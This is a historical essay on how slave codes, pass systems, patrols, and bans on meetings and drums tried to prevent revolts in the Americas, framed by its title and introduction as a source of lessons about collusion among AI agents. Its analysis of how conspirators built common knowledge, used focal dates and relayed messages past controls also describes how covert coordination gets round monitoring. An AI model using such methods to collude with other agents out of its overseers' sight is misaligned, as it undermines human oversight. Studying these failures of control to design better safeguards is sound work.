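# Which Controls on Communication Prevented Slave Revolts, and What This Implies for Groups of AI Agents

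## Slave codes, revolts and what it means to prevent one

For more than two centuries, slaveholders in the Americas tried to keep enslaved people from planning revolts together. They limited where enslaved people could go, whom they could meet, what they could read or write and whom they could trust. Historians have long asked which of these limits stopped revolts, and the question now also interests people who work on AI. Companies run many copies of the same AI model at once, as agents that carry out long tasks with tools such as a browser, and their engineers worry about collusion, meaning cooperation between agents toward an aim that no developer set. Any comparison of the two cases should make clear that enslaved people were human beings with every right to rebel, and that the controls that "worked" on them served the people who enslaved them.

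The evidence comes mainly from the Caribbean, British North America and the United States, and Brazil. Enslaved people far outnumbered everyone else on the Caribbean sugar islands. They were usually a minority on the North American mainland, where South Carolina was the main exception in the colonial period. *Refining Slavery, Defining Freedom* (Giusto, 2012) dates South Carolina's Black majority to 1708, 38 years after the colony was founded. Brazil took in more enslaved Africans than any other country and in 1888 became the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery.

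### The slave codes

A slave code was a law or set of laws that set out what enslaved people could not do and what free people had to do to enforce those bans. Barbados passed the first comprehensive code in an English colony in 1661. The assembly refused the draft proposed by the governor, Humphrey Walrond, so he dismissed it and called a new assembly, which passed the law. The surviving versions date only from 1667, after two amendments, according to Slavery, Law, and Power's *The Barbados Code*.

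Laws of Enslavement and Freedom, an online collection of statutes, reproduces the code's 23 clauses. Most enslaved people who left a plantation needed a ticket showing the times of their departure and return. Overseers had to search the cabins twice a week for runaways and once a fortnight for weapons. Anyone who held a "Council or Conspiracy" to raise a rebellion, which the legislators said people had attempted before, faced martial law. Much of the code regulates white people. In the preamble, the assembly complained that earlier laws had failed because masters neglected them. It therefore fined a master 500 pounds of sugar for each person he let out without a ticket. It also compensated owners for executed rebels with public money, so that no owner would shield a suspect to protect his property.

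Other colonies copied Barbados's slave laws. Laws of Enslavement and Freedom dates Jamaica's first slave law to 1662, while University of Maryland's *Jamaica Slave Code (1664)* dates it to 1664 and traces it to the Barbados act. South Carolina's planters, many of them from Barbados, borrowed heavily from the island's statutes for their 1690 code. The colony's proprietors in England soon disallowed it, and the legislature passed new codes in 1696, 1712 and 1740, according to South Carolina Encyclopedia's *Slave Codes*. Georgia, which had at first banned slavery, adopted South Carolina's code in 1755. France wrote a single code for its colonies, the Code Noir of 1685. Brazil had no equivalent, and slaveholders there relied on Portuguese law and local ordinances.

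Legislators copied whole sentences. A Barbados act of 1688, also in Laws of Enslavement and Freedom, has a long passage on restraining the "Wandrings and Meetings" of enslaved people and their use of drums and horns. South Carolina's legislators repeated it almost word for word in 1740. The wording is 51 years older than the colony's 1739 revolt, so it was not written in response to the drumming in that revolt.

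### The Negro Act of 1740

That revolt began on Sunday, 9 September 1739, near the Stono River southwest of Charleston. About twenty enslaved men seized guns from a store and marched toward Florida, where the Spanish offered freedom to people who escaped from British colonies. Eight months later the legislature passed *An Act for the Better Ordering and Governing Negroes and Other Slaves*, usually called the Negro Act of 1740. Legislators had already spent months debating a revision, according to a reference entry from EBSCO, a publisher of library databases, so the revolt sped up the law more than it caused it. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The South Carolina Slave Code, 1740* calls the act the most comprehensive slave statute of the colonial period.

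The act is a good model case because it restricted travel, meetings, signals and writing together. An enslaved person away from home needed a ticket or a white companion. Justices could disperse meetings, and no more than seven enslaved men could travel a high road together without a white person. A master who let enslaved people beat drums or blow horns was fined ten pounds, and anyone who taught an enslaved person to write was fined a hundred.

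Several less obvious clauses served the same purpose. Legislators barred enslaved people from keeping canoes, raising livestock or trading for themselves, partly because this gave them the chance to "plot and confederate together". Nobody was allowed to rent them a room or a house. Every plantation had to have a white person living on it. When a court put an enslaved person to death, the treasury paid up to 200 pounds, at least half of it to the owner, but it paid nothing for anyone "taken in actual rebellion". An owner who suspected a plot therefore had a financial reason to report it before it became a revolt.

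The legislators also tried, on paper, to reduce the grievances that fed revolt. They capped the working day at fifteen hours in the warmer half of the year and fourteen in the colder half, and they fined masters who withheld food or clothing. They enacted the law for about three years, but their successors kept it in force and made it permanent after the American Revolution. It remained the legal basis of slavery in the state until 1865.

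### What a secret plan needs

People who want to stage a surprise revolt must do four things. They must find partners and agree on a plan that covers the target, weapons and route. They must all know when to act, and know that the others know it too. Everyone who hears of the plan must also keep it secret.

Knowing when to act is hard because it requires what philosophers and economists call common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late but thinks she is the only one who does. Once one of them mentions it aloud, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on indefinitely.

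Whether people join a risky joint action depends on what they know about the others. The political scientist Michael Chwe, in *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge* (2015), imagines millions of people who would each join a march, but only if a million others did. Everyone staying at home and everyone marching are both self-sustaining, because each person does what the others do. To get people to march, organizers have to make the march common knowledge. Thomas and colleagues (2014) tested the idea by having people choose between a certain profit from working alone and a larger one that depended on a partner making the same choice. More people took the risk when the chance of the larger profit was common knowledge between them.

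A rival explanation for why people fail to rebel is that each would rather let others take the risk. In a model by Mehdi Shadmehr, this is the main obstacle when a movement wants something modest, but coordination becomes the main obstacle when it wants to topple a regime. An uprising against slavery fits the second case, although a model of citizens' protests can only suggest how people facing execution would weigh the odds.

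Common knowledge is hard to create in secret. The easiest way to create it is a public announcement, but the enslavers would hear that too. Planners could instead choose a date that stood out to everybody, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Stono began on a Sunday, Barbadian rebels rose at Easter in 1816 and Jamaican rebels at Christmas in 1831. South Carolina's legislators understood the danger, and in 1740 they told masters to take special care on "Saturday nights, Sundays, and other holidays". Once a revolt was in the open, its leaders could recruit openly. According to a colonial report in Miami University's *1739 Account of the Negro Insurrection in South Carolina* (2026), the Stono rebels, by then sixty to a hundred strong, halted in a field and danced, sang and beat drums to draw in more people.

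Recruiting more partners meant trusting more people not to reveal the plan. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who learns of a plan has a 1% chance of revealing it, independently of the others. A plan known to 20 people then has about an 82% chance of staying secret (0.99 to the power of 20). With 100 people the chance is 37%, and with 500 it is below 1%. Real people's decisions were not independent, since fear and loyalty both spread, but a plot large enough to win was still hard to keep secret.

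Each type of control attacked some of these needs and left others alone.

| Control | Main needs it attacked | How |
|---|---|---|
| Passes, and patrols of white men who checked them | Finding partners; agreeing on a plan | Kept people on different plantations apart and slowed messengers |
| Assembly bans | Finding partners; agreeing on a plan; common knowledge | Removed the occasions when many people could talk and see who else was present |
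| Bans on drums and horns | Common knowledge | Took away signals that many people could hear at once |
| Anti-literacy laws | Agreeing on a plan | Made it harder to send written messages, and also to forge passes |
| Mixing people of different languages and origins | Agreeing on a plan; trust | Left fewer people with a shared language or shared loyalties |
| Rewards for informers, members of the enslaved community who reported plans | Trust | Made every new partner a possible source of betrayal |

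### Three outcomes

Slaveholders credited their laws with keeping the peace, which could mean any of three results. A control may prevent a plan from forming, because the people who would have made it never meet or never dare to speak. It may expose an existing plan, or help to crush a revolt that has begun. A single patrol could do any of these. It might turn back a man on his way to sound out a friend about rebelling, arrest a messenger who then revealed the plan, or block a road after the fighting had started.

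The difference was large for the enslavers and larger for the enslaved. Exposure usually ended in mass executions, and it meant that the controls meant to keep people from conspiring had already failed. A revolt that militia crushed in a day had got past every earlier barrier. Most of the events that historians know best therefore fall under exposure or suppression:

- 1675, Barbados: a plot across the island, which an enslaved house servant revealed.
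- 1692, Barbados: another plot, which officials uncovered before it began.
- 1736, Antigua: a plot to blow up the leading planters at a ball, again uncovered in time.
- 1739, South Carolina: the Stono Rebellion. The rebels killed about twenty white colonists before the militia attacked.
- 1741, New York: a series of fires, then trials for a plot whose extent historians still dispute.
- 1760, Jamaica: Tacky's Revolt, with fighting into 1761.
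- 1791, Saint-Domingue: the revolt that ended slavery in the French colony and led to the independence of Haiti in 1804.
- 1800, Virginia: Gabriel's plot to seize Richmond. A storm delayed it and informers revealed it.
- 1811, Louisiana: the German Coast uprising, a march toward New Orleans that militia and troops crushed within days.
- 1816, Barbados: Bussa's Rebellion, which militia and troops put down.
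- 1822, South Carolina: Denmark Vesey's plot in Charleston, which informers reported and whose scale is in dispute.
- 1823, Demerara (now part of Guyana): a rising of thousands, which troops broke within days.
- 1831, Virginia: Nat Turner's revolt. The rebels killed more than fifty white people in two days.
- 1831–32, Jamaica: the Baptist War, a strike and revolt by tens of thousands.
- 1835, Bahia, Brazil: the Malê revolt in the city of Salvador, led by African Muslims. A betrayal forced them to start early.

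### Why the evidence is hard to read

Prevention leaves almost no trace, because archives don't record conversations that never took place. Checking whether places with stricter laws had fewer revolts is misleading, because revolts led to strict laws. *Acts Relating to Slaves*, by Smith and Lockley, describes legislatures as mostly reacting to things that enslaved people were already doing. The historian R. J. M. Blackett, in a comment reprinted in Legal History Blog's *Rugemer on slave law in early Atlantic* (2019), also ties the growing harshness of the codes to mounting resistance. The Barbados statute list in *Laws of Enslavement and Freedom* fits this pattern. A supplementary slave act followed the 1675 plot in 1676, and in 1692, the year of the second plot, Barbados passed a law to encourage enslaved people who "discover any conspiracy". A simple count would therefore pair strict laws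 with frequent revolts, and might even suggest that the laws caused the revolts.

Written laws are also a poor guide to daily life. South Carolina had a general slave code in force from 1712, and Laws of Enslavement and Freedom lists an act against "Negro Insurrections" from 1726, yet the Stono revolt still happened. The controls may have failed, but it is equally possible that hardly anyone applied them. South Carolina Encyclopedia calls enforcement of the 1712 code "frequently haphazard", and enslaved people moved about freely enough to worry planters.

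South Carolina had no other revolt on the scale of Stono after it passed the Negro Act in 1740, but the act may not be the reason, because the colony made several other changes at about the same time. BlackPast's *Stono Rebellion (1739)* lists a prohibitive duty on newly imported captives, a requirement of one white person for every ten Black people on a plantation, and penalties for brutal masters. Any of these could have made revolt less likely without restricting communication. The import duty is an especially strong alternative explanation because it cut the number of recent arrivals, some of whom had been soldiers in Africa. The act was also still in force in 1822, when Charleston's authorities announced that they had found Vesey's plot.

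It is often uncertain what happened in plots that never became revolts, because most of what historians know about them comes from prisoners whom officials had jailed, threatened and often beaten. Under the Negro Act, a court of two justices and three to five freeholders was to meet within three days of an arrest. It could use unsworn testimony from one enslaved person against another, and it could spare some of those it condemned. Prisoners therefore had strong reasons to say what the judges wanted to hear. Frightened officials could exaggerate a few angry conversations into a conspiracy, while a real plot that its members dropped might leave no record. The records of open revolts are also incomplete. The colonists killed many of the Stono rebels on the spot, so there is no testimony from those men about how they planned the march. The legislature afterwards declared the killings as lawful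 as if trials had taken place.

For these reasons, it is much easier to show that a control failed than that it worked. If rebels recruited at a forbidden meeting or travelled on forged passes, the control failed in that case, even if the decades before had been quiet. Claims of prevention need comparison, ideally between places that shared a control and differed in something else. The Junto's *Edward Rugemer, Slave Law and the Politics of Resistance* (2019) reviews one such comparison, by the historian Edward Rugemer. Jamaica and South Carolina both built their slave law on the Barbados code. Yet Jamaica's planters fought a forty-year struggle with the Maroons, communities of people who had freed themselves, and came to depend on a British garrison, while white Carolinians believed they could contain revolt on their own. The code both colonies started from cannot by itself explain this difference.

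## Passes and patrols

Few plantations held enough people to take on a militia, so anyone who planned a revolt had to reach people who lived elsewhere. Legislators required passes, or tickets, to make that difficult. *An Act for the Better Ordering and Governing Negroes and Other Slaves*, the Negro Act of 1740, gives the ticket's wording in its third section. It began "Permit this slave to be absent from" and left blanks for the town or plantation, the parish, the number of days or hours, and the date. The owner, whoever had charge of the person, or somebody acting on their orders had to sign it. An addressed letter could replace the ticket. A person away from home with no ticket, letter or white companion could receive up to twenty lashes on the bare back.

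The ticket form showed the traveller's plantation and how long they could be away, but had no space for a name or destination. Enslaved people could therefore lend each other tickets, and someone with leave to visit his wife could stop at other places on the way. Later passes usually gave a name and destination, but owners often kept the wording vague so that one pass would cover many errands, and patrollers who found this annoying had to accept it. Enslaved people in towns needed tickets less often, because the law required one to leave Charleston but not to walk around inside it.

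The act let any white person stop an enslaved traveller and demand an explanation. If the traveller refused, they could chase, seize and "moderately correct" him, and if he hit back they could legally kill him. But the legislators also had to keep the roads usable for owners' business. They set a fine of twenty pounds for writing a ticket for someone else's slave without the owner's consent, and one of forty shillings for beating, without good cause, an enslaved person on a lawful errand. If the injury kept the victim from working, the attacker owed fifteen shillings for each lost day. The victim received none of the money, which went to the owner and the parish poor.

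### Who rode patrol

Colonies also organized patrols. The historian Sally Hadden, who wrote the main study of slave patrols, traces them to a South Carolina law of 1696, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *Slave Patrols Didn't Just Oppress Enslaved People*. The law required town constables to organize white men to catch, whip and jail enslaved people from the countryside found in town on Sundays. Virginia gave the job to its militia in 1727.

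Georgia followed in 1757 with a law modelled on South Carolina's. A patrol had at most seven men and a district twelve miles square, according to New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Slave Patrols*. A full patrol therefore had about twenty square miles to cover for each rider. The men rode at night, stopped every enslaved person they met and demanded to see a pass. They could enter any plantation without a warrant. They searched cabins for weapons, runaways and stolen goods, and also for books, paper and pens. W. L. Bost, who had been enslaved, told an interviewer in 1937 that patrollers were like policemen, but worse.

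White men in Georgia had to serve on patrols, though they could hire a substitute or pay a fine. Much of the work fell to men who owned no slaves, and many of them resented doing it for the planters' benefit. Hadden found that patrollers in Virginia and the Carolinas came from almost every social class. By the early nineteenth century Georgia's authorities had to pay for service that had been unpaid, and in 1819 members of Savannah's watch earned a dollar a night.

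Patrols often did not ride at all. *How far will they go God knows* (Gismondi, 2012), a study of slave policing in Charleston, collects complaints from grand juries, which were panels of local men who reported on public problems. In 1756 a jury reported that in parts of South Carolina the militia had not mustered for two years and that few people bothered to patrol. In 1773 a Charleston jury found that fewer than half of the watchmen turned up at night and on Sundays, when enslaved people had the most time to meet, and that the watch house was often shut on Sunday afternoons. Some watchmen or their wives also ran drinking houses that sold to enslaved customers. In the mid-1790s a jury in Georgia's Chatham County still complained that it could not get people to patrol.

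Historians disagree about how much we can learn from these complaints. As Gismondi explains, Ira Berlin thinks that planters wanted patrols in general but found it convenient to skip their own turn and to let their own workers travel without passes. Philip Morgan considers the complaints rare, and describes long lax periods interrupted by short bursts of panic. Juries had no reason to report the nights when patrols did their job, so we can't tell from the complaints how often patrols rode. On either account, though, someone who knew the local patrol's habits could probably find plenty of nights when no patrol was out.

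Some planters also came to see patrols as a threat to themselves. Early one morning in January 1821, William Cattell, a planter near Charleston, woke to gunfire. He found a militia captain, Joseph Cole, in the slave quarters, where two people accused Cole of beating them. Cole had also shot Cattell's dogs. He said he was patrolling. Cattell accepted that Cole could search the cabins but insisted on knowing the reason for the beatings, and he later moved his family away to escape the patrols. A judge warned in 1822 that such patrols could be worse than the danger they were meant to prevent. Gismondi argues that rich planters objected above all to poorer men punishing people the planters regarded as their own property. After Vesey's plot in 1822, some of these planters formed a private group, the South Carolina Association, which took control of policing enslaved people.

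### The workers who had to travel

Even a diligent patrol had to let many people through, because the plantation economy depended on their travel. Boatmen and drivers took crops to town and brought goods back. In Demerara, enslaved people sold their own vegetables and poultry at Sunday markets. Owners hired out blacksmiths, carpenters and coopers to employers miles away, and some let these men find their own work in return for a fixed payment. Moses Grandy, who grew up enslaved in North Carolina, recalled in 1844 that one man paid between seventy and ninety dollars a year for him, gave him a pass to look for work, and took twenty or thirty dollars more than that from his earnings. Virginia had laws to restrict hiring, but Barry explains in *Gabriel's Rebellion* that officials seldom enforced them, because merchants wanted skilled workers who cost less than white tradesmen.

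These travellers carried news. In September 1775 John Adams wrote in his diary that two white Georgians at the Continental Congress had told him that news among enslaved people would run "several hundreds of miles in a week or fortnight". The figure is an impression, since the Georgians feared the network that carried the news and could not see into it. But it is believable, because news passed along at thirty miles a day would travel 420 miles in a fortnight.

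Ships carried news much further. Julius Scott's *The Common Wind* (2018) follows the sailors, runaways and market women who spread word of the Haitian Revolution from port to port. Pass laws did little to stop this, because sailors were allowed to be in port and could pass on news just by talking to people there. After Vesey's plot, South Carolina's legislators tried to stop it on shore by ordering sheriffs to jail free Black sailors while their ships were in harbour.

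However, news spreads more easily than a plan, because a rumour can pass between strangers, change on the way and still stir people up.

### Gabriel's plot, 1800

In Virginia, travelling workers also spread a plan. Gabriel was a 24-year-old blacksmith who could read and write. Thomas Henry Prosser held him in slavery on a tobacco plantation six miles outside Richmond, and let him spend part of each month working in the city. Richmond had just under six thousand residents, half of them Black, and about a fifth of the Black residents were free. *Gabriel's Conspiracy and the Election of 1800* (Egerton, 1990) reconstructs what happened, largely from trial testimony.

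In the spring of 1800 Gabriel began to approach other hired craftsmen, starting with those who lived away from their owners. His recruiters used the freedom their work gave them. Sam Byrd Jr. hired out his own time for most of the summer and used it to enlist men in Petersburg, 25 miles to the south, and in Charlottesville, 65 miles to the northwest. He persuaded a Black mail carrier to take messages between Charlottesville and Richmond. Boatmen took word down the James River to Norfolk, and a man named Gilbert wrote his own passes. By the end of July people in at least six towns knew of the plot. The authorities had found nothing, although Governor James Monroe had written to Thomas Jefferson in April about local fears of an uprising.

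The plotters also planned for men in the other towns to gather and wait until they heard that Richmond had risen, which removed the need to agree on an hour.

The plotters had much less success in the countryside. Egerton attributes this to culture and work. The plotters had little in common with field workers, many of whom were Africans or the children of Africans, and feared that a field worker would tell an owner. Field workers also had fewer reasons to leave home, so passes may have widened the gap, but the testimony does not show by how much.

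By August Gabriel needed more men, so he risked recruiting at a gathering. On Sunday 10 August, after a child's funeral on a neighbouring plantation, he invited some of the mourners to drink at a spring and told them the plan. A hundred men would hold a bridge outside Richmond. Another hundred, carrying swords that Gabriel and his brother had made from scythes, would storm the capitol for guns, while fifty more set fire to the warehouse district as a diversion. They would take Monroe hostage and bargain for their freedom. Gabriel asked everyone who would join to stand up. Recruits signed a paper or made their marks, then voted for a leader, and Gabriel easily beat a labourer named Jack Ditcher. Barry adds that the plotters also recruited at religious gatherings, though Egerton finds no sign that Gabriel himself was religious.

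They settled on Saturday 30 August. Country people normally came into Richmond on Saturday nights, so a crowd on the road would have looked ordinary. But that day a violent storm washed away bridges and cut Prosser's plantation off from the city, and Gabriel put off the attack until the next night. Outside Norfolk, nearly 150 people had gathered at a mill and were waiting for word from Richmond.

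Two men named Pharaoh and Tom had meanwhile told their owner, Mosby Sheppard, about the plot, and he rode to warn Monroe. At almost the same time, a man in Petersburg told his owner. The storm may not have decided the outcome, because Monroe might have been warned before the rebels arrived even in good weather.

Patrols became effective only after these warnings. Monroe placed militia at the capitol, the magazine and the penitentiary and sent patrols through the countryside. By 2 September they had arrested twenty people, according to *Gabriel's Rebellion*, a page from Highland, the museum at Monroe's former home. One prisoner, Ben Woolfolk, saved his life by testifying and named Richmond men he had seen on Byrd's list of recruits. Barry reports that Monroe still hesitated to send weapons upriver because he feared the boatmen might give them to the rebels. Gabriel travelled by ship to Norfolk,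 where a man who recognized him turned him in for the reward.

Virginia hanged 26 people, including Gabriel and two of his brothers. Another man, a ship's captain who had carried messages, hanged himself in custody. Egerton reached these figures by comparing death certificates with the state's payments to owners, so they are more reliable than Barry's count of 44 hangings. The Library of Virginia's *Gabriel's Conspiracy* also gives 26. Virginia would have hanged more people if Jefferson had not advised Monroe that "there has been hanging enough". The state sold Ditcher and eight others to the lower South, and it freed Pharaoh and Tom.

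Virginia's legislators then passed new restrictions on enslaved and free Black people. After Gabriel's plot and a second one in 1802, they acted against hiring out and tried to keep enslaved men from piloting boats. These measures targeted the ways Gabriel's messages had travelled. But the old hiring laws had failed because employers, who still wanted the workers, ignored them. In the 1850s, Richmond's tobacco factories still relied heavily on hired slaves.

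### Demerara, 1823

A pass rule became one of the grievances behind a revolt in Demerara, a British colony in South America. Demerara and neighbouring Essequibo had about 2,500 white people and about 75,000 enslaved people. On the coast east of the Demerara River, the missionary John Smith preached to large crowds at a plantation chapel.

Governor John Murray issued an order about chapel attendance on 23 May 1823, according to *The Demerara Rebellion of 1823* (Høgsbjerg, 2023). In *John Smith Diary*, Smith describes people coming to ask him about the order on 24 May and militia captains having it read aloud on the 25th. Military Wiki's *Demerara rebellion of 1823* therefore cannot be right to date the order to 16 August, two days before the rising. Enslaved people had lived with the order for twelve weeks before they rose.

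Murray presented the order as an explanation of a letter that London had sent in 1811. As Smith summarized the order, planters should let nobody attend chapel on a Sunday without a pass, discourage all evening visits and send an overseer to judge the preaching. The captains gave a harsher version to the men they had summoned from each plantation, telling them that nobody could go to chapel at any time without a pass, or hold a religious meeting at home without the manager's permission.

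About fifty people came to Smith's next morning service, which usually drew between 200 and 300. The manager of a plantation called Triumph gave out twelve passes each Sunday for 176 people, so each person could expect one about every fifteen weeks. Managers often held the passes back until ten or eleven o'clock, too late for the morning's teaching. Some refused them to people they disliked, and one told old people who could no longer work that they could not go. The order did not keep people away for long. By 27 July about 400 came in the morning, and at noon at least a hundred sat on the ground outside because the chapel was full.

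On 7 July instructions arrived from London to improve conditions, which included taking the whip out of the fields and ending the flogging of women. Murray published nothing about them in the six weeks before the revolt, but passes could not stop servants from listening to their masters. The politician Henry Brougham told Parliament, in a speech in Hansard's *Motion respecting the trial*, that house servants understood that something good had come and soon told the field workers. Smith recorded that the governor's own servant overheard his master talking with some gentlemen, and on a Sunday told Jack Gladstone, a cooper from the plantation Success, that the king had ordered the slaves freed. That same week Jack's father Quamina, a deacon at the chapel, asked Smith whether it was true.

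The leaders met at Success on Sunday 17 August. Many were craftsmen, boatmen or drivers (enslaved foremen of work gangs), whose jobs let them move around the colony. One of them, Sandy from the Non Pareil estate, said they must "contrive it better than the Barbados business", meaning the 1816 revolt in Barbados, more than 400 miles away. The next day at least 9,000 people rose. They locked up managers and overseers on 37 plantations, according to BlackPast's *Demerara Rebellion of 1823*, and killed only a few white people. Troops and courts then shot or hanged many of the rebels. A court martial also condemned Smith, who was already ill and died in prison the following February.

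It is harder to determine how far the chapel order caused all this. Høgsbjerg calls it a key trigger, and Stabroek News' *The distinctive features of the 1823 Demerara slave rebellion* (2013) lists the refusal of leave to attend church among the main grievances. Smith's employer, the London Missionary Society, also mentioned obstacles to worship in a petition printed in Hansard's *Conduct of Rev J Smith at Demerara*, but it put most weight on the government's silence about the instructions. The Society was defending its own missionary, so it had a strong reason to blame officials.

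Smith's diary records that in May a militia captain threatened to punish a Sandy from the same estate if he held meetings to teach the catechism without his manager's consent. This was very probably the Sandy who spoke on 17 August, so the order had given at least one leader a personal grievance. But Smith also names managers who refused to enforce the order. They included the managers of Success, where Quamina and Jack Gladstone lived, and Bachelor's Adventure, where some 2,000 people later confronted the militia. Smith also heard of the same obstacles to religious teaching on the West Coast, where people did not revolt. The order most likely added to anger already caused by overwork and flogging. The belief that the masters were hiding a grant of freedom better explains why people acted in August.

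### What passes prevented

Passes made long absences difficult. Each pass covered a fixed number of hours or days, and anyone still on the road after that could be arrested as a runaway. Some planters added their own checks. On one South Carolina rice plantation in the 1850s, the overseer signed the back of the pass of anyone who came from the owner's other estates, and people who left the plantation had to bring their passes back signed.

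Under such rules, field workers on plantations far apart could rarely meet often enough to trust each other with a dangerous plan. Both revolts fit this pattern. Gabriel won over few country people, and the leaders in Demerara hoped for support on the West Coast that never came. Passes may not have been the reason, since Gabriel's men distrusted the field workers and a river separated the two coasts, but wider contact would have been easier without passes.

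Passes did little to limit communication on short trips. Enslaved people went to market, visited husbands and wives, and buried their dead, and a patroller who checked their passes could not know what they would talk about when they arrived. The rules also most restricted field workers, who were the least able to organize across long distances. Craftsmen and boatmen, who could organize that widely, had their owners' permission to travel, and few owners were willing to lose money by keeping them at home.

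## Bans on meetings, worship and drums

An enslaved person with a pass could lawfully travel to another plantation, a market or a funeral. Slaveholders used three kinds of ban to control what happened there. Legislators often put these bans in the same clause, which makes them easy to confuse. Assembly bans limited who could gather in one place. Bans on drums and horns limited signals between people who were apart. Bans on unsupervised worship targeted religious meetings that enslaved people led themselves, with no white person listening.

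### What the laws said

In 1702, New York's legislators lowered the number of enslaved people who could lawfully meet from four to three. The colony's 1730 act, excerpted in Friends of Schuyler Mansion's *New York Slave Code of 1730*, renewed the rule as a ban on "above three Slaves" meeting, although some modern summaries say that even three was too many. Under the 1730 wording, four or more could meet only if they were all working for their owners.

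The French Code Noir of 1685, translated in the National Park Service's *Transcription of "The Code Noir" (The Black Code)*, instead banned gatherings of enslaved people with different owners, even for weddings. It did not limit how many people from one plantation could gather for a dance. The ban targeted ties between plantations, which a revolt needed most.

South Carolina's Negro Act of 1740, *An Act for the Better Ordering and Governing Negroes and Other Slaves*, mostly left justices of the peace to decide which meetings were dangerous. A justice could order bystanders to help him break up a meeting, and anyone who refused owed five pounds. The act set a size limit only for groups on the high roads, and that limit counted only men. It was easier to enforce because any passer-by could see whether a group had eight or more men.

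| Law | What it banned | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Code Noir, 1685, article III | Public worship in any religion except Catholicism, and meetings for it | Punishment as rebels, also for masters who allowed it |
| Code Noir, 1685, article XVI | Gatherings of enslaved people with different owners, by day or night, even for a wedding | At least whipping and branding; possibly death for repeat offenders |
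| New York, 1702 | Meetings of more than three enslaved people, except at work for their owners | Up to 40 lashes |
| South Carolina, 1740, section VII | Any meeting that "may disturb the peace or endanger the safety" of the king's subjects | A justice could disperse it, search for weapons and arrest suspects |
| South Carolina, 1740, section XXXVI | Drums, horns and other loud instruments; public meetings or feasts of people from other plantations | Ten pounds, paid by the master who allowed it |
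| South Carolina, 1740, section XLIII | More than seven enslaved men together on a high road without a white person | Up to 20 lashes, which anyone who saw them could inflict |

The South Carolinians took their drum clause from Barbados but weakened it. The Barbados act of 1688 required masters to search the cabins every week and burn any instruments they found, and it fined those who did not fifty shillings sterling. South Carolina's legislators left out the search and set a fine of ten pounds in local currency, worth less than forty shillings sterling. The fine also applied only if somebody reported the planter within a month. The informant could keep half of it, but few people would have wanted to take a neighbour to court for that.

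New York's limit failed within ten years. In April 1712 about twenty-five enslaved people met in the city at midnight with guns, knives and hatchets. They set fire to an outbuilding, waited for white residents to come and put it out, and killed nine of them. A watchman could have used the limit to break up a daytime group on a street corner, but the rebels needed to gather only briefly before they attacked, and they chose an hour when few people would see them.

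### Why a meeting does more than a message

Suppose a recruiter visits twenty people one at a time. Each learns the plan but has only the recruiter's word that the other nineteen have agreed to it. The twenty would need 190 one-on-one conversations for each person to hear a promise directly from every other. At a single meeting, all twenty can hear the promises at once and see that everyone else has heard them, which makes the promises common knowledge.

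People at a meeting can also judge one another by seeing who hesitates, who drinks too much and who agrees only after looking around the room. Gabriel asked the men at the spring to stand up if they would join him. Standing up in front of the others was risky, so it was better evidence of commitment than agreeing in private.

A meeting also made betrayal more damaging. An informer who had been at a meeting could name everyone there, while someone a recruiter had approached alone might be able to name only the recruiter. Planners therefore had good reason to hold few meetings and invite only people who could recruit many others.

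Drums did only part of what a meeting could do. Everyone within earshot knew that others had heard the signal too, but they could not see who had decided to act on it. A drum could signal the start of an agreed plan or call bystanders to a revolt already in the open, but it was a poor way to build trust.

Some drummers could send more than a simple signal. *Drums and Power* (Rath 2000) explains that in many languages spoken between modern Ghana and eastern Nigeria, changing the pitch of a word can change its meaning. Drummers from this region could imitate the pitch of speech, so people who knew the language could follow what they played. Planters did not understand this and worried mainly about how loud the drums were.

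In Antigua in 1736, the leader of a plot planned to announce the revolt in daylight, at a military dance with drums playing a particular beat, according to a newspaper report that Rath quotes. White people and enslaved people outside the plot could watch without understanding the message. If the report is right, the dance would have given the plotters common knowledge in front of the people they meant to attack. But the report appeared after officials had uncovered the plot and begun executing people, so frightened colonists may have imagined some of the details.

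### Stono, 1739

The Stono rebels also used drums. Butler (2022) points out in *The Stono Rebellion of 1739* that nearly everything known about their march comes from one letter, written in Charleston in October 1739 and printed in London the following March. The writer described the first twenty men as "Angola" and named their captain as Jemmy. Once they had guns, they marched with flags flying and two drums beating, calling out "Liberty". Over ten miles they at least tripled in number, then stopped in a field to dance and drum for more recruits.

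Drums had no known part in the planning. In the letter's account, the drumming began after the twenty men had chosen their target, and nobody recorded how they had agreed on it. They came from the same part of Africa and had Sundays free, which may have been enough for them to plan together.

The drums may have helped the revolt to grow, although the letter's writer could only guess why the rebels were drumming. Rath describes how soldiers in Kongo and Angola learned hand-to-hand fighting as a dance set to drums, so the rebels may have been dancing in the field to prepare for battle as well as to call for recruits. The lieutenant governor, William Bull, had met them on the road by chance and escaped to raise the alarm, and their halt in the field gave the militia time to catch up. The drumming could also have helped the militia find them, since anyone near enough to hear it and join the rebels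 was near enough to report where they were.

### Did the drum ban prevent another Stono?

Before 1740 South Carolina's planters feared African drumming but tolerated it, and their militia often used enslaved men as drummers. Rath finds that mentions of enslaved people playing drums almost disappear from the colonial records of South Carolina and Georgia after the 1740 ban. He concludes that slaveholders enforced the ban fairly thoroughly.

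By contrast, Butler (2021) writes that the authorities suppressed drumming in Charleston but planters tolerated it in the countryside. A watercolour from about 1790, by the owner of a plantation in the Beaufort area, shows people dancing to a banjo and a small drum. One picture cannot show how common drums were, but it makes the lack of written evidence harder to interpret. Planters who allowed drums had no reason to record that they were breaking the law. Even in Charleston, militia officers went on using enslaved drummers, and legislators confirmed this exception in 1750.

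Rath argues that fiddlers also carried on the banned drumming in a quieter form. He knows of only one notice in the *South Carolina Gazette* before Stono in which an owner described a runaway as a violinist, but such notices became more common in the decades that followed. His best example comes from Henry Ravenel, a white South Carolinian who remembered a fiddler at a plantation Christmas playing a jig on three or four low notes while another man beat time with sticks. Rath may be right about the music, but a fiddle could not call people from the next plantation, so planters still gained something from the switch to fiddles. However, fiddlers travelled to play at dances, where they could hear planters talking.

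The colony had no second Stono after the drum ban and the rest of the Negro Act, but the prohibitive tax on imported captives may also explain this. The tax lasted from April 1740 to April 1745, according to Butler (2018), in *The End of the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*, and war with Spain and France disrupted shipping until 1748, so very few captives arrived from Africa in the 1740s. Morgan (2025), in *Colonial Restrictions on the Slave Trade, 1700–1774*, confirms that the tax was meant to protect the colony from further revolt. Legislators also tried to attract more European settlers, according to Visit St. Augustine's *The Stono Rebellion at a Glance*. We therefore can't tell from the quiet of the 1740s which measure mattered.

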